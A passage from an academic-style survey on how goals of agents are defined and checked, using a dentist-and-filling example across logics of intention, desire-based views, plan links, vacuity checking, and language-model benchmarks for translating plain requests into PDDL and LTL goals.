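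Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its activations. The reconstruction labelled about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have made many of its mistakes because it represented the grid inaccurately, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal, and its behaviour alone would not have distinguished these explanations.

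This improves on the first step of Dennett's method, because the observer has some evidence of what the agent believes and doesn't have to assume that it believes what it should. But the reconstruction is rough, and overall the model's actions fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. The researchers altered the model's choices only when they changed the activations in every layer at once, so they have not established that the model's picture of the grid guides its actions. They also supplied the goal in the prompt. They looked for the model's beliefs about where the goal was, and did not test whether the goal was its own.

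### Agents that are given their goals

Other researchers avoid ascribing goals altogether. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) defines entities, action and perception, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. More commonly, researchers give the agent its goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) defines a learning agent's goal as a compact code that specifies which goal to pursue, paired with a function that measures the agent's progress. In the standard set-up, the experimenter provides both.

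Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define an agent by how well it does on goals supplied in this way. Their agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Goals are formulas of temporal logic, such as "eventually reach state *s*". They can be combined in sequence, or joined by "or" so that achieving either is enough. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

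An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ for goals up to depth *n* if, for every such goal,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. If a goal is impossible, the required success rate is zero, so every agent meets it.

The theorem is that such an agent's policy contains a model of its environment. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate *P̂* whose error satisfies

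|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if an agent does at least half as well as possible on every goal up to depth 101, and *P* is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. For an error of at most 0.01, the depth would have to be 10,001. Greater depth can therefore make up for a high failure rate.

The proof uses goals that Cifuentes (2026) sets out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* to infer probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives: either turn left now and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or turn right now and have it open more than *k* times. An agent that is good at achieving goals will choose the more likely alternative, so its first turn shows us which one is more likely.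 We repeat this with other values of *k*. If the agent switches from right to left when *k* is about 30, the probability that a press opens the door is about 0.3.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that at least two actions are available, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The dentist example fails the last condition, since a patient can never return to the state before a tooth was filled. They also assume that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes these two assumptions, but requires an agent that chooses at random to have a failure rate below one half.

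The depth of the goals also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if nothing about the probabilities can be learned from its policy. But the agent may not have to meet the definition in full. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that failed completely on some goals, and they could still recover the probabilities with a low average error.

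Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't show which goals the agent has of its own. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from a policy and a goal, so they have to know the goal already. An agent that meets their definition would pursue pain as readily as a filling if told to, and the definition doesn't specify what the agent would do if given no goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no explicit label for their task and see only their own history, so any knowledge of the world has to be in their memory.

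MacDermott and colleagues suggest ascribing a goal to an instruction-following agent by letting the utility function depend on the instruction as well as the outcome. The goal that fits best may then be to do whatever the instruction requires. This gives the agent one stable goal instead of a new one with every request, but an observer can find it only by testing the agent with many different instructions.

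Colas and colleagues focus on agents that generate their own goals, which they call *autotelic*. Such an agent might invent the task of stacking two blocks, practise it, and reward itself for succeeding. An observer can sensibly ask which goals the agent sets itself and look for the answer in the part of the program that produces them. Colas and colleagues follow a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a "cognitive representation" that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. By that definition, Dennett's thermostat has no goals, even if ascribing goals to it would accurately predict when it turns off the boiler.

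## Whether foreseen side effects count as goals

In the dentist example, *filled* and *pain* have the same value in every state the patient can reach. The patient knows this and goes anyway, for the filling. A theory of goals should count the filling as a goal but not the pain, and many formal theories have trouble doing so. Logicians call this difficulty the *side-effect problem*. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), part of a survey of theories of agents, presents it as a weakness of defining goals in terms of possible worlds, and also uses a dentist example.

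### How an end differs from a side effect

Bratman illustrated the difference with two wartime pilots, in a passage that Di Nucci quotes in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. Both pilots expect the deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber expects them as a side effect.

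The difference affects what else each pilot plans. An agent that intends something must work out how to bring it about and must avoid other plans that would prevent it. If the school were closed for the day, Terror Bomber would need a new plan, while Strategic Bomber could go ahead. Likewise, the patient has to find a way to get to the dentist's but doesn't have to make sure the drilling hurts.

Side effects can still influence planning. Strategic Bomber worried about the deaths before deciding that the military gain outweighed them. In Rao and Georgeff's example, someone who expects a visit to the dentist to be painful may decide to bring a strong painkiller. This person treats the pain as a circumstance to plan for, as they would treat rain on the way.

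Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, because one can do something intentionally without intending to do it. *Two Faces of Intention* argues for this with an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, each with a target that is hard to hit. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but trying for both improves the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, they hit it intentionally. But they didn't intend to hit it. If they had, they would equally have intended to hit the second, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible.

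This distinction helps explain why the law can treat side effects differently. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it counts as "obliquely" intending the deaths, because they were extremely likely. By that standard, the patient intends the pain. Bratman thinks concern with responsibility can reasonably affect which actions we call intentional without changing our account of what the agent was aiming at. A theory of goals has to correctly identify what the agent was aiming at.

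### Formulas and chosen worlds

A classical goal is whatever formula the user writes, so it can include *filled* and omit *pain*. If ordinary drilling is the only way to fill the tooth, the planner finds the same plan for the goal {*filled*} as for the goal {*pain*}. The plans can differ if the dentist also offers an anaesthetic, which adds an action that fills the tooth without causing pain. The goal {*pain*} still requires ordinary drilling, but two plans of equal length now achieve {*filled*}, and nothing in that goal favours the painless one. Omitting *pain* from the formula keeps it from being a goal, but also leaves out the patient's dislike of it.

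In Cohen and Levesque's theory, pain is a goal whenever the filling is, because the patient doesn't believe that a painless filling is possible. The theory distinguishes the two by defining a persistent goal as one that the agent drops only after coming to believe it achieved or impossible. Suppose the patient hears about anaesthetics before the appointment and stops believing that fillings always hurt. The patient still chooses only worlds with a filling, but some of these are now painless, so pain is no longer a goal. The patient dropped it for neither of those reasons, so pain was never a persistent goal, although the filling was.

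Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if the agent stops believing in the link between the filling and the pain. If a patient never doubts that link, every chosen world includes pain for as long as they pursue the filling, and they come to believe that the pain has happened at the same moment they come to believe that the filling has. Pain then passes the test for a persistent goal. It also passes the test for an intended outcome, because the patient expects to cause it by their own actions.

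Cohen and Levesque could correctly reply that their logic contains no general law leading from a persistent goal to its expected side effects, since an agent can always change its mind about what causes what. But this is the wrong reason for excluding a dental patient's pain from the patient's goals. Two patients might think exactly alike on the way to the dentist, though one of them will read a leaflet about anaesthetics in the waiting room. On this theory, pain may be a persistent goal for one and not for the other. A patient whose tooth already hurts doesn't have the goal of being in pain either, but only because an agent must believe that an achievement goal is currently false. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that a trace of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision.

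Rao and Georgeff's own solution is to add a goal tree in which the filling is painless. This works however firmly the patient believes that fillings cause pain. But goals and intentions in their logic are still closed under implication, so an agent with the goals "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" also has the goal *q*. They note that a weaker semantics, due to the logician Brian Chellas, would partly fix this, but they keep the traditional kind.

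### Giving up closure

Khaitovich and Özgün set a stricter standard. They list four principles, any one of which is enough to give a logic of intention the side-effect problem:

- If *p* logically implies *q*, an agent that intends *p* intends *q*.
- The same holds if the agent merely knows that *p* implies *q*.
- If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, an agent that intends one intends the other.
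- The same holds if the agent merely knows that they are equivalent.

Rao and Georgeff's logic satisfies the first principle, so by this standard it still has the side-effect problem. The dentist example violates the fourth principle, because the patient knows that either both the filling and the pain will happen or neither will.

The problem arises in normal modal logics, which Konolige and Pollack rejected as a way to represent intention. In these logics, an agent intends whatever is true throughout a chosen set of worlds, so if *q* is true wherever *p* is, an agent who intends *p* also intends *q*. Rao and Georgeff choose a different set, which can remove a particular side effect, but the agent still intends everything that follows from what it intends. Konolige and Pollack instead use a graph of separate intentions, which would link *at-dentist* to *filled* and leave out *pain*, so the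 patient doesn't intend the pain.

This works only if *filled* and *pain* are different sets of worlds, so the model has to include worlds that no plan can produce, such as one with a painless filling.

A proposal by Beddor and Goldstein, which Khaitovich and Özgün discuss, has the same limitation. It makes intentions depend on the agent's *decision problem*, which divides the possible worlds into options. An agent can intend one option or a disjunction of several. For example, someone choosing whether to take the bus, take the tram or walk to the railway station can intend to take "the bus or the tram" and decide between them later. The patient's decision problem could be whether to have the tooth filled. If painless fillings count as possible, "pain" is neither option, so the patient can't intend it. If they don't, "pain" and "a filling" are the same option, so a patient who intends the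 filling also intends the pain.

Khaitovich and Özgün's logic also considers what a proposition is about, so an agent can intend one of two equivalent propositions without intending the other. They show why this is needed with another dental example, in which a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to the treatment, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth, but he doesn't intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them.

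Some gaps between intending *p* and intending its consequences come from ignorance. A vegan who doesn't know that cysteine comes from animals, for example, may not intend to avoid it. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the dental patient's case by control, since he can reduce the risk but has no control over the risk that remains. This explanation does not carry over well to the patient in the dentist example, who can bring about both the pain and the filling by going, and avoid both by staying at home. If control means being able to make something happen or prevent it, the patient controls both. Khaitovich and Özgün mention newer accounts that tie control to explanation, but the patient's decision to have the tooth drilled explains the pain as well as it explains the filling. The two differ because the patient acts for the sake of the filling and not for the sake of the pain.

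### Desires and unreachable outcomes

If goals are desires, the patient's pain isn't a goal, because the patient prefers less pain, all else equal. The test for this preference compares a painful filling with a painless one. No plan can reach the painless filling, so the test works only if the outcomes include all eight states.

Wellman and Doyle's test no longer distinguishes *filled* from *pain* if only the three reachable states count as outcomes. The test applies only to pairs in which both outcomes exist, and no two reachable states differ only in *filled* or only in *pain*. So *filled*, "not filled", *pain* and "no pain" all pass vacuously, whatever the patient wants. Since each passes along with its negation, none of the four is a strict goal.

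We could try to repair this by removing an attribute, but the result depends on which one we remove. Within the three states, *filled* determines *pain*, so the description is what Wellman and Doyle call redundant. If we remove *pain* and keep *at-dentist* and *filled*, the test compares having the tooth drilled with sitting at the dentist's untreated. The patient prefers the drilling, so *filled* becomes a strict goal. If we remove *filled* and keep *pain* instead, the test compares the same two states, and *pain* becomes a strict goal.

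Even with all eight states, the desire view does not capture Bratman's distinction. Terror Bomber may regret the children's deaths as much as Strategic Bomber does, and may prefer, all else equal, that they live. On this view, the deaths are then not a goal for either pilot, although Terror Bomber has to plan for them. The view correctly excludes the patient's pain, but it would also exclude a means the agent dislikes.

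Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), claim to avoid the side-effect problem by using degrees of belief and desire. Each state has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, as in possibility theory, and a degree of desirability. An agent believes a proposition to degree 1 if every state in which it is false has possibility 0. Its desire for a proposition equals the desirability of the least desirable state in which the proposition is true. The agent adopts the most desirable goal among those that are most possible.

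Their proof uses a patient who believes that having a tooth fixed inevitably hurts.

| State | Possibility | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Filled, with pain | 1 | 1 |
| Filled, without pain | 0 | 1 |
| Unfilled, with pain | Any value | 0 |
| Unfilled, without pain | Any value | 0 |

The patient desires a filling to degree 1, because both states with a filling have value 1. The patient desires pain to degree 0, because being in pain with an unfilled tooth has value 0. The filling is therefore a goal and pain is not, even though the patient is certain that the filling will cause pain.

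As in the other proposals, this result depends on an outcome that the patient in the dentist example can't reach, which here is pain without a filling. By the same definition, the patient desires "a filling with pain" to degree 1. The only reason this formula isn't a goal is that da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's procedure picks the least specific of the most desirable formulas.

The proposal describes a patient who would rather not feel pain, but it gives painful and painless fillings the same desirability. If we add a desire to avoid pain that is as strong as the desire for a filling, three of the four states have desirability 1. The procedure then selects the goal "a filling or no pain", which is already true before the patient leaves home. With a weaker desire to avoid pain, it still selects the filling. The proposal shows that a logic need not turn every expected side effect into a goal,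 but the goal it selects for a particular patient depends on how that patient's desires combine.

### The anaesthetic test

If a goal is a place in a plan, a foreseen side effect is not a goal. The graph of the patient's plan contains *filled* but not *pain*, because the patient takes no step in order to feel pain. This answer doesn't need any unreachable states, but it does need access to the plan. An observer who sees only the patient's behaviour can't tell which of the two the patient wanted. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) makes the general point that one could discover every effect of an action and still not know which of them was the reason for it.

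An observer using Dennett's method assumes that people want to avoid pain unless there is evidence otherwise, and can quickly conclude that the pain of a dental filling is not one of the patient's goals. If an agent's interests are unknown, the observer has to change the circumstances and see how the agent responds. For example, if the dentist offers an anaesthetic, a patient who wants only the filling can accept it, but one who wants the pain has to refuse.

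MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness shows how much this helps. In the original example, a patient who had the tooth drilled scored 2.20 for wanting a filling and 2.20 for wanting pain. Adding drilling under anaesthetic as a fourth action gives 16 possible sequences of two actions. Two of them fill the tooth, and one of those two also causes pain. The new scores are as follows.

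| What the patient does | A filling | Pain | A painless filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, drill with anaesthetic | 2.08 | 0.06 | 2.77 |
| Go, drill without anaesthetic | 2.08 | 2.77 | 0.06 |

Accepting the anaesthetic is good evidence that the patient didn't want the pain. Refusing it is weaker evidence that they did, despite the high score, because the patient may dislike needles or be unable to afford the injection. The patient also has to believe that the anaesthetic works, since someone who thinks it is useless may refuse it without wanting any pain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an operational definition of intention for AI agents, in which what an agent intends depends on its own beliefs about causes, which may be wrong.

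A second test can help with an ambiguous refusal. Suppose the patient learns that they will be in pain this evening whatever they do. Someone who was going to the dentist's for the pain then has no reason to go, but someone who wants the filling still does. The travelling dentist provides the opposite test, since a filling at home removes the reason for the trip only if the patient was going for the filling. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* describes actions as "listening" to some of their effects, and these tests are ways to find the effects that influence whether the patient goes. Which effect the patient wanted is a separate question from whether the trip was deliberate, and *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) likewise treats intended outcomes and intended actions separately.

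Di Nucci's discussion of the two pilots suggests a limit to such tests. Suppose both pilots have the same overall aim and believe that killing the children and destroying the munitions would each weaken the enemy. Di Nucci asks why their intentions then differ. Bratman can answer that they have settled on different plans, since people often have to choose between options that serve their ends equally well. But if Strategic Bomber learned that the munitions plant was empty, this pilot might decide to bomb the school after all. That would show what the pilot was willing to do next, not that the deaths had been a goal all along. Similarly, a patient who accepts an anaesthetic might have wanted the pain until the offer made them think again. The test is informative only if the patient's purpose stays the same while the options change.

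For the original example, in which there is no anaesthetic, the verdicts are as follows.

| View | Is pain a goal? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A proposition to be made true | Only if the user names it | The formula; the plan is the same either way |
| What holds in chosen worlds (Cohen and Levesque) | Yes, and a persistent goal if the patient never doubts the link | What the patient will believe later |
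| What holds in chosen worlds (Rao and Georgeff) | Not necessarily | An extra goal tree that the patient believes impossible |
| A separate intention (Konolige and Pollack) | No | Worlds that no plan can produce |
| A graded desire (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi) | No | The low value of pain without a filling |
| A desire, with all eight states | No | Preferences about unreachable states |
| A desire, with the three reachable states | Only in the weak sense, as is its absence | Having no pair of states to compare |
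| A place in a plan | No | A record of what each step is for |
| An ascription that explains behaviour | Undecided without an assumption about what patients want | What the patient would do if the options changed |

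## How each definition lets a goal be specified and checked

A patient who wants a painless filling might write down only the goal {*filled*}. This goal doesn't mention pain, so the plan "go, drill" achieves it even though the patient ends up in pain. A designer therefore has to check both whether a plan meets the stated goal and whether that goal matches what the person meant. A program can often do the first check. The second also depends on the person, and the five definitions differ in how much they help with it.

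### Simulating the plan

If a goal is a proposition, the designer writes it as a formula, and a program called a plan validator simulates the plan to check whether it satisfies the goal. Planning researchers commonly use a validator called VAL. A validator begins with the starting state, confirms that each action's precondition holds before applying its effects, and evaluates the goal in the last state. For a temporally extended goal, it evaluates the formula over the whole trace.

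For "go, drill", the simulation passes through the states ∅, {*at-dentist*} and {*at-dentist*, *filled*, *pain*}. The goal {*filled*} holds in the last state, so the plan succeeds. The plan "drill, go" fails at the first step because the patient isn't at the dentist's when the drilling should start. The work grows only with the length of the plan, so checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one.

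Validation doesn't cover anything the formula omits, such as the pain. It also depends on the description of the actions. If the modeller forgot that the surgery closes on Mondays, the planner and the validator both use the same incorrect description, and a plan to go there on a Monday passes.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Suppose the designer writes a rule about the treatment instead of a goal for the final state: "whenever the drill runs, the tooth is filled". In temporal logic, this is

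□(*drill* → ○*filled*),

where *drill* is true whenever the patient is about to have the tooth drilled. The plan "go, drill" satisfies the formula, but so does "wait, wait", because the drill never runs and so the rule is never broken. People who verify hardware and software call this a *vacuous* pass.

A common way to detect a vacuous pass is to replace part of the formula with something that is always false and repeat the check. Replacing *filled* gives "whenever the drill runs, something impossible happens", which means "the drill never runs". The plan "wait, wait" still passes, so its original result didn't depend on what happens to the tooth. The plan "go, drill" fails the new version, which shows that it originally passed because the tooth was filled. A designer who wants the tooth filled can add ◇*filled*, which "wait, wait" fails.

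The same method can reveal mistakes in a model. A *model checker* is a program that tests a formula against every history a model allows. The rule about the drill passes in the dentist example, and this result is meaningful because some histories include drilling. If the modeller had left out the action "go", nobody could reach the drill. The rule would still pass, but so would "the drill never runs", which would alert the modeller to the missing action.

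Such mistakes are common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that about 20 per cent of specifications typically pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) cites other studies in which users did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, "whenever the drill runs, the tooth is filled or the patient is in pain" still passes if we delete either half of the "or", so a broad definition of vacuity flags it. But the drill does run, and the designer may have no reason to change anything. Ben-David and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where the triggering condition never occurs, including when that condition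 is a sequence of events. In their experience, these cases always reveal a problem, and checking for them adds almost nothing to the running time.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard. It also reports that no equivalent check exists for the hand-written commands or tests that the software running AI agents often uses to decide whether a task is finished.

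A specification can also pass because it requires too little. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification that a language model wrote for a program that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it would allow "b" to become "Q". It also excludes valid inputs such as "+". A verifier accepts this specification without errors, as it does an empty one that allows any result. In planning, the equivalent of the empty specification is the proposition that is true in every state, which the null plan achieves.

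Deliberately breaking a program can expose a weak specification. In the letter-case example, a tool makes 33 altered versions of the program, and the specification's score is the number that the verifier rejects. The score can rank specifications, but it doesn't identify what to fix. A designer could similarly remove the drilling from a plan and confirm that the check fails.

None of these methods would reveal that the patient forgot to mention pain, because the goal {*filled*} is neither vacuous nor empty, and the check correctly fails when the drilling is removed.

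### Testing choices against preferences

If a goal is a desire, the designer specifies preferences that hold when all else is equal. The designer also lists the attributes those preferences refer to, because using a different set of attributes can change the goals. The checker compares the plan's outcome with the other outcomes the agent could reach. The choice of plan fails if any of those outcomes ranks higher under the stated preferences.

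Every choice in the dentist example passes if the goals are *filled* and "no pain", because these goals rank none of the three reachable states above another.

The designer can add that the patient doesn't care about location. This reduces the number of unranked pairs from 18 to 4, out of the 28 pairs that the eight states form. But all four compare a painful filling with an unfilled tooth that doesn't hurt, which is the choice the patient has to make, so the test still rejects nothing.

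The same preferences are much more useful if the dentist offers an anaesthetic, because the patient can now get a painless filling. Drilling without the anaesthetic fails because it is worse than the painless filling only in causing pain, and sitting untreated in the waiting room fails because it is worse only in leaving the tooth unfilled. Staying at home passes until the designer adds that location doesn't matter, which leaves only the painless filling.

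How much the test can reject therefore depends on the options as well as the preferences. The patient can help check the preferences, because comparisons between outcomes are easy to phrase as questions. To check whether *filled* is a goal, the designer can ask the patient about four pairs of states, with the states in each pair differing only in the filling.

### Proving what an agent program will do

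If goals are defined as what holds in the worlds an agent has chosen, a designer wants to know how the agent's beliefs and goals will change as it acts. Logics of agency describe such changes, but for a long time nobody could use them to verify actual agent programs. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues say in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that this was because goals were conditions to bring about in the logics but actions to perform in the programming languages. Their language, GOAL, stores goals as conditions and comes with a logic for proving what its programs do.

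A GOAL agent has a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a set of rules for choosing actions. It can have a goal only if the goal is logically possible and the agent doesn't already believe it is true. By default the agent is blindly committed, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, so it drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal. The programmer can override this with an instruction to drop a goal.

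These goals differ from Cohen and Levesque's in two ways. First, the language doesn't check whether an agent's goals can all be achieved in one history. Second, the logical consequences of a goal are also goals unless the agent already believes them, but effects that the agent merely believes will follow are not. A patient who is certain that fillings hurt can therefore have a filling as a goal without having pain as one.

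A GOAL program for the patient needs two rules, with B for "believes" and G for "has the goal":

B(¬*at-dentist*) ∧ G(*filled*) → do(go)

B(*at-dentist*) ∧ G(*filled*) → do(drill).

The designer also describes when each action is possible, how it changes the agent's beliefs and which beliefs it leaves alone. These descriptions include *Hoare triples*, which state what is true before and after an action. For example,

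{B(*at-dentist*)} drill {B(*filled*)}

means that if the patient believes they are at the dentist's and has the tooth drilled, they will then believe the tooth is filled.

A program may have a huge number of possible runs, but the logic makes it possible to prove things about all of them by examining one rule at a time. Suppose the designer wants to prove that a situation φ always leads to ψ. It is enough to show that, whenever φ is true and ψ isn't,

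- every rule either keeps φ true or makes ψ true
- at least one particular rule makes ψ true.

The proof also assumes *fairness*, meaning that the agent never stops considering any of its rules. For the patient, it has two stages:

1. At home, only the rule for going applies. Going makes the patient believe they are at the dentist's. They still don't believe the tooth is filled, so they keep the goal.
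2. At the dentist's, only the rule for drilling applies, and it makes the patient believe the tooth is filled.

Together, these stages prove that a patient who starts at home with this goal will eventually believe that the tooth is filled.

In the worked example by de Boer and colleagues, an agent buys two books online, Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Its four rules cover going to the shop's website, searching for a book, putting it in the cart and paying. The program doesn't specify which book to find first or whether to pay for both together. The proof has seven main steps and shows that the agent will end up believing it has bought both books, whatever order it chooses.

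The conclusion is about what the agent believes, so it would hold even if a payment had failed without the agent noticing. The proof also relies on the designer's description of the actions, in which searching the shop's website for a book always leads to that book's page, so it doesn't cover books the shop doesn't stock. Nor does the proof show that the user wanted these books.

### Inspecting the links in a plan

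If a goal is a place in a plan, the designer or the planner records what each step is for. The checker confirms that each step produces the condition in its causal link, that a later step needs that condition, and that nothing in between can destroy it. It can then work back from the dummy step *finish* and flag any step that serves no purpose.

Checking the links can reveal flaws that simulation misses. "Wait, go, drill" passes a simulation because the tooth ends up filled, but the links from *finish* lead back only to drilling and going, so the checker flags the waiting as unnecessary. It also rejects a plan for the goal {*filled*} that records *pain* as the purpose of drilling, because *finish* doesn't require pain.

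If a plan passes, each step could serve its recorded purpose, but the agent may have a different reason for taking it, such as going to the surgery to have lunch with a friend. The designer can test this by cancelling the drilling and seeing whether the agent's new plan still includes the trip.

### Varying the situation

If a goal is defined as something observers ascribe to explain behaviour, the designer can list candidate goals and test situations, then work out what an agent with each goal would do in each situation. The designer doesn't have to write a goal into the agent. The predictions below assume that the patient understands the situation and takes no unnecessary steps.

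| Candidate goal | The original example | A travelling dentist has already filled the tooth painlessly |
|---|---|---|
| A filled tooth | Go, drill | Stay at home |
| Pain | Go, drill | Go, drill |
| Being at the dentist's | Go | Go |

The second situation distinguishes all three candidates. A measure of goal-directedness can turn such comparisons into scores when the behaviour is less regular.

The test covers only the goals on the list. In both situations, someone who wants treatment from one particular dentist would behave like the patient who wants pain, so a designer who hadn't considered that goal would draw the wrong conclusion. Offering an anaesthetic would help tell these two patients apart. But no finite set of tests can rule out every goal that would change the patient's behaviour only in an untested situation.

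### Translating plain requests into formal goals

Most users would rather state a goal in ordinary language than write a formula. Researchers have studied whether language models can translate these statements into formulas, and the experiments also show how often a translated goal passes formal checks but fails to match what the user meant.

Many of the experiments use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. In PDDL, a domain file describes the actions, and a problem file describes the starting state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and correct problem files, about stacking blocks, robots that carry objects and robots that paint floor tiles. Of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent had a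 solution, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. In the dentist example, a comparable error would be translating "I need a filling" as {*at-dentist*}. A plan that only involves going to the dentist's would achieve this goal but leave the tooth unfilled.

Checking whether a translation is correct is hard because different files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues first add to each goal every fact that is true in all reachable states that satisfy it. They then look for a way to match the objects in the two files that makes the problems identical.

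By this method, {*pain*} would be a correct translation of "I need a filling", because the same single reachable state satisfies both goals and both therefore expand to {*at-dentist*, *filled*, *pain*}. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) instead finds a plan for the translated problem and checks whether it achieves the reference goal. {*pain*} passes this test too. The mistranslation is harmless in this model, but would stop being harmless if someone added an anaesthetic, because the two goals would no longer have the same plans.

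Newer models do much better on Planetarium problems. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models about 60 of these problems per run, along with the domain file, and allowed two repair attempts after feedback. The table shows the models' results when the prompt contained no worked example.

| Model | Source | Valid syntax | Plan found | Right meaning |
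|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Results were less clear for problems that involve time or numerical quantities. Between 93 and 100 per cent of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed every check that didn't use the reference answer, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched that answer. A reasonable file that describes the problem differently counts as a mismatch, so the share with the right meaning could be much higher.

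The feedback came partly from a language model that compared each file with the English description. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The model had accepted 3 files that didn't match the description and rejected 8 that did. In one set of problems, GPT-4.1 mini's files passed the checks more often after repair (42 per cent, up from 40), but the share that matched the reference fell from 67 to 57 per cent.

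Some requests have no correct translation because the model lacks the necessary fluents. The dentist example has no clock, so it cannot express "fill my tooth before noon". *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) included such requests in a test for video-game developers. Employees wrote 90 goals in plain language, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. The available planning models could express half of the 90. Six language models from 2025 had to translate each goal or explain why they couldn't, and they were right 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

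Only one of their 540 answers had invalid syntax, but each model gave a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that had no translation. This happened more often before Balyo and colleagues added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. The task was easier than in Planetarium because the models had to write only the goal, not the starting state.

Translation into linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses the operators □, ◇ and ○, is harder. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems when given no examples. One incorrect translation required an output at the moment a system entered a certain mode, although the original requirement allowed the output to come later.

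The same mistake in the dentist example would be to translate "if I go to the dentist's, I want my tooth filled" as □(*at-dentist* → *filled*). This formula requires the tooth to be filled on arrival, so every plan that includes the trip fails. Only plans in which the patient stays at home pass, and they pass vacuously, so a vacuity check would catch the mistranslation. A better formula is □(*at-dentist* → ◇*filled*), which the plan "go, drill" satisfies.

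More recent models still make many errors on complicated formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas at random, wrote each in English in four ways, and used a program to check whether the models' translations of the English were equivalent to the original formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 68 per cent of the time without examples and 69 per cent with them, while GPT-5.5 was right 63 and 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some had up to nine nested temporal operators, far more complex than anything a patient would ask for.

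Some of the errors were in the English. Language models had written three of the four versions, and reviewers inspected those that no model could translate back correctly. The reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points.

The formulas in that experiment used placeholders such as "proposition 1", so the models didn't have to match phrases to fluents. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also tested this matching, using older models. With five examples in the prompt, 78.2 per cent of GPT-4o's formulas had valid syntax but only 14.7 per cent had the right meaning, mainly because the model used the wrong propositions or invented new ones.

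All these experiments compare translations with a known correct answer or with an expert's judgement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that there is no reference formula or set of reference histories for a new domain, so the user has to help check the translation. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this possible for someone who can't read the formula:

- Bayat and colleagues turn the formula back into English with fixed rules and ask the user to confirm the result before the system acts on it.
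- Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, have the language model explain which part of the formula corresponds to each phrase in the request. They also suggest drawing the formula as a timeline.
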